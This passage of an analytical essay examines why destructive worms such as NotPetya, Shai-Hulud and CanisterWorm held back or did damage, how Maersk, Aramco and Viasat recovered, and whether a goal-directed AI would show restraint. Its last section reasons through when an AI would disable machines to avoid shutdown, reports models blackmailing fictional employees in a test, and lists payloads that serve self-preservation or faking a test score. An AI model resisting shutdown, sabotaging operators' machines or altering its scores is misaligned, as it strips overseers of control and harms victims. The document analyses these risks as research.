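The operation took two months and hit one company, while NotPetya spread around the world in a few hours. The group may have changed its approach because it feared repeating NotPetya, or simply because it preferred to hit the intended target. ESET thought the group's attacks on grain companies were meant to weaken Ukraine's economy, and also disabling a Danish shipping company, as NotPetya did, would not help with that.

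Other destructive malware also relies on human control. SC Media's *Microsoft details GigaWiper destructive backdoor assembled from older tools* (2026) describes a program that attackers install after breaking into a system. It gives them several numbered commands for destroying data, so a person decides when and where to use them. Since attackers can destroy data this way, destructive worms may be rare because many attackers have found self-spreading programs a poor way to do it, rather than because they have given up destruction.

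Research on restraint can't rely on incident counts alone, because a low number of severe incidents could mean either that governments chose not to do harm or that they tried and found it difficult. The best evidence for restraint would be a case in which a government had a working destructive tool in place and declined to use it, but governments keep such decisions secret. Stuxnet comes closer to such evidence than most cases because its limits are visible in the code.

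### Curiosity and scruple

Weaver and colleagues cited the Morris worm as one written out of curiosity and called it an experiment that escaped, though Morris's intentions were mixed. The Xerox researchers, who kept their worms from writing to disks, are still the clearest example of worm writers with scruples.

Worm authors motivated by curiosity can still do damage. Weaver and colleagues also cite the ILoveYou worm of 2000, or Love Bug, which a student had designed and proposed as a thesis project before its release. It stole passwords and overwrote many of its victims' files.

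"A Taxonomy of Computer Worms" lists pride and power as a motive separate from curiosity. It describes attackers who want to show off their ability to hurt people and who typically choose victims at random. The same person could have both motives. A hobbyist who writes one worm to see whether it works may write the next to impress friends, who would be less impressed by a harmless one.

Moral objection is the hardest explanation to test because it leaves so little evidence. Usually we have only a program that does no deliberate harm and an unknown author. A few worms, such as Welchia, appear to have been written with good intentions, but they are little evidence of what the many other worm writers intended. There is more evidence that worm writers lacked interest in destruction than that many of them thought it was wrong.

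### Shai-Hulud, 2025–26

The recent worm Shai-Hulud shows more directly how attackers decide which machines to spare, because some versions contain the rule in their code. It spreads through npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made packages of JavaScript code. According to Unit 42 (2025), the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, the first version appeared in September 2025. It searched programmers' computers for passwords and tokens, which are strings of characters that let software log in to an account. When the worm found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of the victim's packages, which other programmers then installed.

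A second version followed in November. Unit 42 reported more than 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 user accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 infected packages on 25 November, and Kaspersky later counted more than 800.

This version could also destroy files. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the security company Koi as saying that the worm tried to destroy the user's entire home directory, which holds their personal files, if it could not log in to an account or secure lasting access. Unit 42 gave a similar account and called the behaviour "punitive sabotage". Kaspersky's *Shai Hulud 2.0, now with a wiper flavor*, published on Securelist, describes the condition more exactly. The worm first looked for the victim's GitHub token and, if there was none, tried to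 find one it had stolen from someone else. It wiped the files only if it had no valid token for either npm or GitHub.

A machine in that position was no use to the attackers, because the worm couldn't send out anything it found there or use the victim's packages to infect anyone else. In terms of the formula for Witty, the machine would have caused no new infections whether or not the worm destroyed its files. The attackers had designed the payload so that the damage didn't reduce how much data they stole or how far the worm spread.

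It is much less clear how much damage the wiper did. The 25,000 repositories mostly show where the theft worked, and the wiper would not have run in those cases. Kaspersky reported blocking more than 1,700 attacks but did not say how many people had lost files. Poor programming also limited both the theft and the destruction. According to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*, the security company Aikido found that the worm sometimes failed to copy its main file into a new package, leaving only a harmless installer.

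The attackers then seem to have changed their minds about wiping data. A December 2025 variant no longer included the wiping code, and Cyberwarzone's *Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack* took this as a sign that they valued keeping access more than destroying data. That is a reasonable guess, but the variant barely spread, and Aikido's researchers thought it might have been a test.

In May 2026, a version known as Mini Shai-Hulud brought the wiper back for a different purpose. SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that the design "punishes remediation." Infinum, a software company that had to deal with the malware, explains in *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* that it left a program running in the background that checked every minute whether the stolen token still worked. Cancelling a stolen token is normally the first thing a victim should do, but in this case it would have deleted the programmer's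 home directory.

Weaver and colleagues had described this kind of payload in 2003, before they had an example. They called it coercive and imagined a worm that would do no damage as long as the user left it alone. The threat gives an attacker more time to use what the worm has stolen. But it works only if the victim knows about it, so someone who cancels the token without knowing loses the files.

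The method soon spread beyond one group. Akamai reported that someone published the worm's complete code on the evening of 12 May 2026. After that, an attacker needed much less skill to release a similar worm, with or without the wiper. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* that CrowdStrike had found another npm worm that could destroy files on programmers' machines. In August, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* described a Shai-Hulud variant that installed a data-stealing program.

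In October 2026 researchers found a related worm in an npm package for Tensorlake, a service for running AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) says that this worm could also wipe a home directory if the victim cancelled a stolen token. The researchers noticed the infected package about 11 minutes after it was published, so the worm had little time to spread.

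### CanisterWorm, March 2026

CanisterWorm was more openly destructive. Its makers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, had been using another worm since December 2025 to break into companies' cloud systems, steal passwords and demand money. ThaiCERT's *New “CanisterWorm” Malware Targets Kubernetes via npm* (2026) dates CanisterWorm to 20 March and says the group had placed malicious code in more than 45 npm packages.

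Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the group then added a wiper for systems that used Iran's time zone or had Farsi as their default language. If such a system had access to a cluster, a set of machines that run software together, the wiper would destroy the data on every machine in it. According to OffSeq's *CanisterWorm Gets Teeth*, machines outside Iran instead received a backdoor, which gave the group continued access.

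Attackers have long used language settings this way. Paxson noted that the first version of Code Red defaced websites with a message only on machines set to English. TeamPCP instead used the setting to decide whose data to destroy.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, told Krebs on Security that no one could reliably tell whether the wiper had destroyed anything. It was active only briefly, and the group kept taking it down and changing it. At times the address that delivered the malware sent visitors to a joke music video instead. Eriksen thought the whole Iranian campaign might have been a bid for attention. CanisterWorm shows that a group was willing to put a wiper in a worm in 2026, but it is poor evidence of what such a worm would do at scale.

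### Whether restraint lasts only while it pays

Shai-Hulud fits this idea well. In November 2025 the worm spared useful machines and attacked the rest. In May 2026 it spared machines for as long as the stolen token worked. Under both rules, the safety of the victim's files depended on their value to the thief, not on the thief's scruples.

Many of these worms share code or copy one another's methods, so they are not independent examples and provide less evidence than the number of outbreaks suggests. The Hacker News also quoted the security company Wiz, which thought that different people might have been behind the September and November versions. If so, the difference between the two versions might reflect a change in who was using the worm more than one group losing its restraint.

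The rule also doesn't cover attackers who want something other than money. Witty's creator gave up a network of 12,000 machines to corrupt their disks. TeamPCP sought profit, but it was prepared to give up Iranian machines that it could have robbed, either for politics or for publicity. In both cases the attacker wanted something that a working machine couldn't provide. Stuxnet's creators had no commercial interest in the office computers they spared, so profit can't explain their restraint.

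For worms that steal, though, the conclusion is fairly strong. Attackers can add a destructive payload with little effort, have done so several times since late 2025, and can set it to run only when destroying files would no longer interfere with the theft. Cancelling a stolen token ends the attacker's access, and so removes the reason to leave the files alone.

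## Did restraint or preparation make recovery possible?

Victims of past worms may have recovered because attackers showed restraint and left the data alone, so removing the worm was enough. Or they may have recovered because they were prepared, with backups, spare capacity and people to call on. In that case, most of them would have recovered from a destructive worm too, only more slowly.

The Morris worm and Slammer don't show whether restraint or preparation mattered more, because both explanations predict a quick recovery when there is nothing to restore. Attacks that were meant to destroy are a better test. If preparation matters most, their victims should have recovered, mainly by using what they had arranged beforehand. If restraint matters most, they should have lost a great deal for good or escaped only by luck.

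### Maersk after NotPetya

NotPetya got into Maersk through its office in Odessa. Most of the damage took seven minutes, according to a talk by Andrew Powell, who became the company's head of information security a year later (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, 2019). Adam Banks, the technology chief who ran the recovery, put the losses at 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, 2019). In the Copenhagen office, eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

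Much of the company's data survived. Columbia's case study reports that the recovery team found backups for most of the individual servers. Banks repeated this account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) and added that the mainframes and the storage network had escaped infection. They escaped because NotPetya was a Windows program and they ran something else, not because the attackers chose to spare them. The index to the backups was on an infected server, which made the backups harder to use.

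The serious gap was in Maersk's domain controllers, about 150 servers that recorded who was allowed to use which system. They copied their records to one another so that staff could rebuild any one from the rest, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. Without a surviving copy, the team could restore a server but could not easily give anyone access to it.

One of Maersk's controllers had survived because a power cut took its office off the network before the worm arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the records, so an employee carried the drive out by hand. Columbia's case study places the office in Ghana, with a handover in Nigeria on the way to Britain. Banks and Powell both place it in Lagos, which is probably more reliable. Either way, Maersk's plan had failed, and the records survived because of a power cut.

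Banks estimated that the drive saved as much as four weeks. Rebuilding the servers and PCs took ten days with it, so without it the work might have taken five or six weeks. On that estimate the company would still have recovered, though the delay would have been extremely expensive and might have put a weaker company out of business. Nobody can check the estimate, and Powell recalled that at the time the company thought it had nothing to restart the network from. Even with the drive, restoring the access records took nine days, and Powell thought a company should aim to do it in one.

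The rest of the recovery took hard work and little luck. According to Banks, Microsoft broke the encryption, but only one machine at a time, which was too slow to be useful. Staff instead loaded a clean copy of the company's software onto each PC, and Maersk trained its sales and support teams to do this so that the specialists could work on the servers. In ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, spoke of "new" servers and PCs but also called the job a reinstallation. "Reinstallation" fits Banks's description better, so Maersk seems to have replaced much more software than hardware.

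The ten days cover only the main rebuild. The systems that ran the shipping terminals took two weeks to fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Full recovery took nearly two months by Columbia's account and three months by Banks's. Banks also put the cost at $700 million before counting lost revenue, more than double what Maersk had told investors. He was speaking eight years later, so Maersk's published figure is the better one to use. However, Maersk's own staff suspected that figure was too low, according to Columbia's case study.

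Outside help mattered a great deal, but its scale is unclear. Banks recalled 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM on top of his own 2,000, as well as cloud engineers borrowed from companies that NotPetya had missed. Columbia's case study gives a figure of up to 600 Maersk and Deloitte staff at the emergency centre at any one time, and Deloitte describes a team of just over 130. Banks may have been counting everyone who helped in any country. Port authorities also helped by letting Maersk move goods for four weeks and file the customs papers afterwards.

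Better preparation could also have made the attack much smaller. Maersk had patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. Its staff had also planned and budgeted for dividing the network into separate sections, but the work never went ahead, reportedly because it didn't count towards executives' bonuses. The day before the attack, an administrator with rights over the whole network logged in to the server that ran M.E.Doc, and NotPetya picked up the password. Banks guessed that tighter control of such accounts would have limited the infection to 400 or 500 machines instead of 55,000. He was speaking in hindsight and had a lesson to teach, but even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, that one measure would have spared Maersk about nine-tenths of the rebuilding.

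The Maersk case mostly supports the view that preparation made recovery possible. The attackers showed no restraint inside the company's Windows network. Maersk recovered using backups, money and borrowed staff, and luck shortened the recovery by several weeks.

### Saudi Aramco after Shamoon

On 15 August 2012, with most staff away for Ramadan, malware called Shamoon began wiping computers at Saudi Aramco, the national oil company. It overwrote files and the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility and gave political reasons. The group had set out to destroy 30,000 machines, so it was not showing restraint either.

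Accounts of the recovery conflict. Aramco said it had cleaned about 30,000 workstations and returned them to service, and that its main internal network was running again ten days after the attack (The Register, *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits*, 2012). Two months later, Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, said in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012) that more than 30,000 computers were useless and "had to be replaced". Chris Kubecka, a consultant Aramco hired after the attack to secure its overseas offices, said in CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) that the company flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia, bought 50,000 hard drives at a premium, and took five months to bring its systems back. Aramco did not respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm this.

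All three had reasons to slant their accounts. Aramco wanted to reassure its customers, Panetta was urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, and Kubecka was about to present her account at a hacking conference. The accounts can still be reconciled. Ten days could be the time Aramco needed to get its main services running, and five months the time it needed to finish a more secure network. Overwriting a disk doesn't usually damage it, so Aramco could have reused its drives, but fitting new ones may have been quicker and would have preserved the old ones as evidence. If so, Aramco restored its computers with new drives, and Panetta's word "replaced" was too strong.

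Aramco paid to have its order filled ahead of other customers' orders. Kubecka's claim that the purchase also raised prices for everyone who bought a hard drive over the next few months is hard to believe, because manufacturers were shipping hundreds of millions of drives a year at the time.

Aramco's isolated production networks and its wealth limited the damage. Shamoon never reached the networks that ran oil production, and output held steady at 9.5 million barrels a day. Arabian Business reported that Aramco had invested heavily in protecting its production systems, whereas Shamoon targeted PCs, email servers and other less critical equipment. Office staff went back to typewriters and fax machines, and the company stopped selling oil to domestic tanker trucks, then after 17 days began giving it away to keep supplies moving. Few businesses could afford to do that, and Kubecka thought an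 attack of this size would easily have bankrupted a smaller one.

Aramco recovered because it had separated its most important systems beforehand and could pay to restore the rest afterwards, and luck played hardly any part.

### Viasat's modems, February 2022

The Viasat attack comes closest to a payload ruining the equipment itself. Attackers got into the network that managed KA-SAT, a satellite internet service, and sent commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' built-in memory, so the modems could no longer connect. The attackers sent these commands centrally, as in the 2025 attack that wiped the Ukrainian grain company's computers, and nothing copied itself from modem to modem.

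Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* describes the modems as "not permanently unusable". The company found no damage to their components and no sign of tampering with its official software, and a factory reset would restore them fully. Yet it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Viasat* reported. Data Center Dynamics' *Viasat our network was hit by a multifaceted and deliberate cyberattack* explains that some modems could receive a repair over the air, but for the others a new modem was the most efficient way to restore service. Modems that were offline couldn't download a repair, and posting new ones was presumably easier than talking thousands of households through a reset.

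Viasat's network was mostly stable within hours and fully stable within several days, according to Defense Daily. Individual customers had to wait for a replacement modem. Technicians could have repaired the disabled modems, but these were scattered across thousands of homes, so in practice Viasat had to replace them. It could do so only because it was able to obtain tens of thousands of spares.

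It is unclear whether the attackers held back. They may have chosen not to damage the modems more permanently, or the management commands may not have allowed it. The attack coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the attackers needed only to cut people off for a while, so lasting damage would have added little.

### What three large survivors can't show

Shamoon and the Viasat attack had few victims, unlike a global worm outbreak. Shamoon hit Aramco, and Panetta mentioned a similar attack a few days later on RasGas, an energy company in Qatar. The Viasat attack hit a single satellite network. Aramco and Viasat could therefore still call on outside suppliers and consultants. Their recoveries are good evidence that a well-funded victim can recover from deliberate destruction, but almost no evidence of what happens when thousands of victims need the same help in the same week.

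NotPetya damaged many companies, about 600 according to Powell and 7,000 according to Banks. When Banks called the head of Microsoft for help, he learned that he was not the first to ask that day. But most of the world's large companies were unharmed, so some of them could lend Maersk their engineers.

The cases are also a biased sample, because Maersk, Aramco and Viasat were rich and survived to describe what happened. Powell believed that NotPetya had hit two large American companies harder than Maersk, but he didn't name them. A small firm that lost its records and closed would probably not have described the attack at a conference. Recovery could therefore have depended on attackers' restraint for a business like a dentist's office, even if it didn't for Maersk.

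### Slammer with a wiper

Slammer could plausibly have carried a wiper and run it after the ten minutes in which it reached nearly all the vulnerable machines, since Witty, a worm not much larger, corrupted disks a year later. The outcome of such an attack would have depended on several facts, only a few of which are available.

| Fact needed | What is known |
|---|---|
| Machines infected | At least 75,000 |
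| How many were main database servers and how many were desktop PCs | Not known |
| Share with a usable backup out of the worm's reach | Not known |
| Age of those backups | Not known |
| Technicians available and time needed per machine | Not known for 2003; Maersk's figures suggest between an hour and two and a half days |
| Spare hardware | Hardly needed if the wiper erased only disks |

The range for technicians comes from dividing the work at Maersk by the 49,000 machines it rebuilt. With 600 people working for ten days, each machine took about an hour. With Banks's 12,000 people, each took nearly two and a half working days. The lower figure leaves out local staff, and the higher one probably includes people who spent little time on the rebuild. For 75,000 machines, the total would be between 9,000 and 180,000 days of work. Slammer's victims were spread over a great many organisations,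 most of which had someone who looked after their computers, so the work would have delayed the recovery without preventing it.

A wiper would have helped in one respect. The traffic that jammed networks in January 2003 would have died down sooner, because a machine that can't start can't send probes.

The permanent loss would therefore have depended on backups. If one infected machine in ten had no usable copy of its data, 7,500 databases would have been lost for good, rising to 37,500 if half had none. The share without backups may have been high, because many victims didn't know they had the bundled version of SQL Server, and people rarely back up a database they don't know about. Some of the better-run organisations would have kept a live copy on a second server, but the worm would have reached that server too if it had the same flaw, just as NotPetya reached all of Maersk's connected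 domain controllers. However, the forgotten databases were probably the least valuable, and main servers were the most likely to have offline tape backups.

Preparation would have been enough for every Slammer victim with a good backup, even if the worm had carried a destructive payload. Victims without a good backup kept their data only because it had no such payload, whether its author was holding back or hadn't finished it. Nobody knows how many victims were in each group, and nobody had reason to count them because nobody had to restore anything.

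### How much rests on one machine in ten

Weaver and Paxson's worst-case estimate assumed that, thanks to backups, only 10 per cent of victims would lose valuable data. With their other figures left alone, the total depends on that share, p, as follows:

total damage in billions of dollars = 42 + 100p

At 10 per cent, this gives their $52 billion. Every further ten percentage points adds $10 billion, and above 42 per cent, lost data costs more than everything else in the formula combined. The assumption matters much more than it appears to in the original sum, where data loss comes to only $10 billion.

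The formula also treats each machine's loss as a separate event, but backups tend to fail together. Maersk had backups for most servers but lost all of its domain controllers because of a single design decision. An average loss of 10 per cent could mean that every company loses a tenth of its data, which most could bear, or that one company in ten loses everything.

Backups affect downtime as well. Weaver and Paxson allowed two working days for each machine, but Maersk's employees waited nearly two weeks for their PCs, even though the company had backups and a lot of help. Ten working days at $35 an hour would raise the cost of downtime from $560 to $2,800 per machine and the total for 50 million machines to $164 billion, more than if every machine lost its data but was running again in two days. This estimate is too pessimistic because people found other ways to work (Maersk's employees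 took orders over WhatsApp). But it suggests that being able to restore a backup quickly is about as valuable as having one.

### The case for resilience

These numbers are relevant to a wider dispute about how to prepare for dangerous uses of AI. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for relying on resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "resilience" to mean steps taken in advance that make harm less severe and shorter.

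They argue that experts disagree so widely about where AI is heading that a policy built on one forecast could do serious damage if the forecast is wrong, whereas better defences are worth having under nearly any forecast. By contrast, they think nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted organisations, would be hard to enforce and would make society brittle, because safety would depend on those organisations never failing.

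They also argue that the main defences should be where attacks arrive. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's mail filter can check where it came from and what it links to. Defenders can also use AI. Software that finds security flaws has tended to favour defenders, because they can run it on their own programs before release.

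In a guide to the essay that September, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later, in a joint piece with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, they accepted that things would not stay normal if AI able to match people at nearly everything arrived and spread within the decade. Their confidence in resilience therefore applies if AI develops more slowly than that.

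If the restraint explanation is right, society's record of recovering from cyberattacks comes mostly from worms that left data intact, and it overstates how resilient society is. Most victims have never had to restore everything at once, so they don't know whether they could. Maersk is good evidence for this, because it was a large company with backups and a fail-safe for its controllers, yet it discovered the flaw in the fail-safe only on the day it needed it. Maersk also had no plan for losing all of its technology, as Banks admitted.

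The argument for resilience holds even if past recoveries relied on attackers' restraint, because it rests more on uncertainty about the future than on the history of worms. If people are less ready than they believe, they have reason to prepare more. Reliance on restraint would do more to weaken the idea that resilience can replace prevention, because that idea depends on how well recovery works after an attacker has done the worst they can.

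### What offline backups can and can't do

Some defences work whatever the attacker intends, so the mildness of past payloads is no reason to doubt them. A worm can't overwrite a disconnected backup tape or a protected copy of a device's built-in software. Viasat's modems were repairable because a factory reset still worked.

Many organisations had moved away from them, however. Banks pointed out that companies had spent millions replacing tapes with online backups, and that anything attached to the network must now count as a target. Powell claimed that NotPetya was designed to destroy online backups, but it may not have needed to be, since a backup server running Windows on the same network was as exposed as any other machine. Banks's remedy was to disconnect one set of backups each week in rotation, though a victim could still lose up to a week's work. In 2019 he thought that nobody had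 solved the problem for backups kept in the cloud.

An intruder with an administrator's password could also corrupt each new backup for months before doing anything visible, because even an offline copy has to be connected while someone writes to it.

Altered records are harder to recover, because backups copy the false figures along with the true ones. If the oldest copy is 90 days old and nobody notices the changes for 120 days, no clean copy is left. If someone notices after 60 days, a clean copy exists, but restoring it erases 60 days of genuine work. The only real protection is a separate record to check against, such as paper receipts or a customer's own accounts.

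Backups cannot make stolen data secret again. The attackers who wiped Sony Pictures' computers in 2014 had been inside its network for months and copied its data before destroying it. Over the next three weeks they published nine batches of files, including more than 47,000 Social Security numbers, according to Fortune's *Inside Sony Pictures hack* (2015).

Finally, the number of companies hit at once limits recovery. Maersk drew on engineers from companies that were still working, but still couldn't find enough USB sticks in the shops. If a hundred companies of its size were hit together, they would need 60,000 people at the same time by Columbia's count of the people in the emergency centre, or a million by Banks's count of outside staff, and many would need the same skills. Aramco got its hard drives by paying more than other buyers, which works only while those buyers can wait.

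## Would a goal-directed AI system have the same reasons to hold back?

Many of the reasons why people seldom released destructive worms came from their circumstances. They could go to prison, they wanted money, or they needed the infected machines to keep working. An AI system's circumstances are different, so some of these reasons may not apply to it. Much depends on who or what chooses the payload, because AI could be involved in a destructive outbreak in three quite different ways:

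- A person uses AI to write or steer a worm and chooses the payload.
- Someone gives an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) an ordinary task, and the agent does damage along the way.
- An AI system pursues a goal of its own against its operators' wishes.

### When a person chooses the payload

Human motives still matter if a person chooses the payload. The attacker may want money, fear arrest or dislike destroying other people's work. In this case, AI mainly changes how many people can attack.

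Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. His main example is biology. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the skill and discipline. An AI system that could guide the loner through the work would break the correlation. Amodei thinks the same applies wherever causing great destruction currently takes a lot of skill.

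Worms seem to fit this description. Weaver and Ellis thought that nobody before Witty's author had combined skill with substantial malice. If skill and malice seldom met, past payloads were mild partly because few of the people who wanted to destroy data could write a worm that spread. The number of people likely to release a destructive worm is roughly:

destructive authors = people able to write a worm that spreads × share of them who want to destroy data

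Suppose that 10,000 people have the skill to write a worm and one of them wants to destroy strangers' data. If AI raises the number of able people to a million and the newcomers are no more malicious, there will be 100 people who want to do so. If the newcomers are ten times as likely to want destruction, there will be nearly 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the newcomers' motives could matter as much as their number.

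Amodei describes most individual attackers as disturbed people who behave unpredictably and irrationally, in a passage of the essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He thinks the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI. If he is right, the threat of prison will also do less to deter these new attackers, because it has little effect on people who don't weigh consequences.

The comparison with biology has limits. Making a worm spread was harder than making it delete files, so AI would make the most difference by helping with spread. Even without AI, making a worm was taking less skill, since worm authors could copy one another's code. Most newcomers would presumably be after money, like most criminals now. Destructive worms could therefore become much more common while remaining a small share of all worms.

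AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, but this won't stop every attacker. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. The worm doesn't depend on an AI company's service, so no company can cut it off.

### The argument from instrumental goals

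When no person chooses the payload, whether an AI system would hold back depends on what it has reason to do. The usual argument starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal.

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist being switched off because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. It would do all this even if nobody had given it a wish to survive or any hostility towards people.

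In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would get further if it had more computers and nobody switched it off.

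Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of part of this. They divide the world into n regions and give the agent a score for the state of each one. The agent tries to maximise the total:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there stays the same whatever happens. It can still act in that region to gain resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if doing so doesn't use up resources it needs for other things, its total score will be at least as high as before, and higher if the new resources help it elsewhere. The agent therefore takes them unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. It will trade and cooperate only while that raises its score more than taking what it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim this only so far as their simple model applies to reality.

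Applied to worms, the argument implies reasons for both restraint and damage. A working computer is a resource, so a system that needs computers has reason to keep them running. Erasing the owner's files gains it nothing unless it needs the disk space. But Bostrom also concluded that an agent like the pi calculator would often have reason to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". A system that expects people to switch it off may therefore have reason to disable the computers they would use to do so.

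A rough rule combines the two effects. Disabling a machine serves the system's goal if:

reduction in the chance of shutdown × cost of shutdown > value of the machine while it works

The reduction in the chance of shutdown has to allow for the attention the damage would attract. Suppose the system would lose 1,000 units of whatever it is pursuing if it were shut down, and each machine is worth one unit. Wiping an ordinary office PC would alert the owner and make shutdown more likely, so the system should leave it alone. If disabling an engineer's machine cut the chance of shutdown from 50 to 45 per cent, the system would gain 50 units and lose one. It could therefore spare thousands of PCs and still attack the one machine that threatened it.

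Bostrom qualified his argument by noting that a system has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. He added that software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy to achieve its goal, and that more resources may not be worth acquiring for a system with weak technology or strong rivals.

### Which of the old reasons carry over

The need for working machines applies most clearly to an AI system that runs on the computers it infects. Guan and colleagues' worm runs its language model on infected machines with powerful graphics chips, and infected machines without such chips send their queries to those that have them. A payload that disabled the machines with the chips would leave the worm unable to plan further attacks. The worm also took days to spread through a small network, so its hosts had to keep working much longer than Slammer's.

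The worm's need for working computers protects some victims much less than others. The worm would lose little if a cheap device stopped working, and an AI system running in a distant data centre might not need its victims' computers at all. This need also does little to protect data, because a computer can run a language model just as well after someone has stolen or altered the owner's records. An agent with an ordinary task would also stop needing the machines once it finished.

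Testing may be less of an obstacle than it was for earlier attackers. Weaver and Paxson thought that a worst-case worm would have to work the first time, but Guan and colleagues built a worm that can change its approach when an attack fails, and they tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines. An AI system acting against its operators' wishes would find testing harder, because its operators might be watching the computers it used and a failed test could give it away. Adapting helps only when a failed step can be retried, and a system can't undo a botched attempt to encrypt someone's files. When an agent does damage during an ordinary task, probably nobody has tested the harmful action beforehand, because nobody intended the agent to have a payload.

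The profit motive would partly apply to an AI system. Money is useful for almost any goal, so a system might want it, for example to rent computers. It would then have the same reason as a criminal to keep a machine running while the machine earned it money. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, though, that reason would disappear once the system found a better way to get what it wanted. An agent doing an ordinary task may have no reason to keep the machines it affects intact unless its operators make that part of the task.

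For an AI system, the nearest equivalents to prison are shutdown and retraining. The threat of either could deter a system that needs to keep running with its present goal. But it could also provoke the system to attack its operators' computers, because a system with access to them might be able to stop the operators from switching it off, whereas a burglar can't normally stop the police from making an arrest.

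A threat also deters only if behaving well avoids the penalty. If operators shut down every system that copies itself without permission, a system that has already copied itself gains nothing by sparing people's files. For an agent with an ordinary task, the threat that matters is the one to its operators, because a company that might have to pay for the damage has good reason to limit what its agent can reach.

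Trained values are an AI system's closest equivalent to scruples. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a document of values and principles, and tries to give them a stable character rather than a long list of rules. Amodei, who runs the company, thought it realistic to train Claude in 2026 so that it would almost never go against the spirit of this document. He has an interest in sounding confident, but he also reports that in one laboratory test Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown, and that other companies' models often did the same.

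Trained values could be more dependable than human scruples because every copy of a system starts with the same ones, but this also means the copies can fail together. Suppose 100 worm authors each have an independent one per cent chance of having no scruples about erasing data. On average, one of them will lack scruples, and there is practically no chance that all 100 will. If 100 copies of an AI system instead share a one per cent chance of the same flaw, the average number of flawed copies is still one, but there is a one per cent chance that all 100 have it. Amodei points out that AI companies use similar training methods and may build most systems from a few base models, so even different products could fail together. Such failures would be especially hard to recover from because so many victims would need help at once.

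An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes may still have some of the restraint they intended. For example, it might ignore an instruction to stop but still avoid erasing strangers' files, just as Morris broke into other people's computers without deleting anything.

Agents with ordinary tasks can do damage because training taught them the wrong behavior. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to harvest trees in places where there were plenty. It learned to chop them down as fast as possible but not when to stop, so it caused deforestation when it was put somewhere new, even though it wasn't trying to destroy the forest.

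### Three invented goals

The table uses three simple goals to show how much the most useful payload depends on what a system is trying to achieve. In each case, the system is assumed to pursue its goal single-mindedly and without scruples.

| Goal | Payload that serves it | What recovery would require |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Hidden remote control that leaves files alone | Reinstalling the infected machines |
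| Avoiding shutdown | None if the system can copy itself elsewhere; otherwise, one that disables the machines people would use to stop it | Finding the copies, or rebuilding the disabled machines |
| A higher test score | A change to the recorded score | Noticing the change and checking it against a separate record |

Suppose a system seeking computing power has taken over 10,000 machines, each giving it one unit of computing a day. Over 90 days, the machines would provide 900,000 units if they kept working and none if the system wiped them on the first day. To keep competitors out, it might patch the holes it used to get in, as Welchia did. The owners' files would be at risk mainly if the system needed the disk space.

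Side-effect damage is a greater danger with this goal, because a system that tries to use all the spare capacity it can find could overload machines and networks. Giving it a modest goal might not help. Bostrom imagined a system that only had to make 32 paperclips. It could then keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it had no better use for them.

A system that wants to avoid shutdown might do best to copy itself to a computer its operators don't know about. If it can't, its best option under the rough rule is to disable the few machines that could stop it. Such an attack would be narrow but could still do a lot of damage, as Maersk found when it lost nearly all of its domain controllers. Wiping computers everywhere would be a poor choice, because it would risk the electricity supply and networks the system needs to run.

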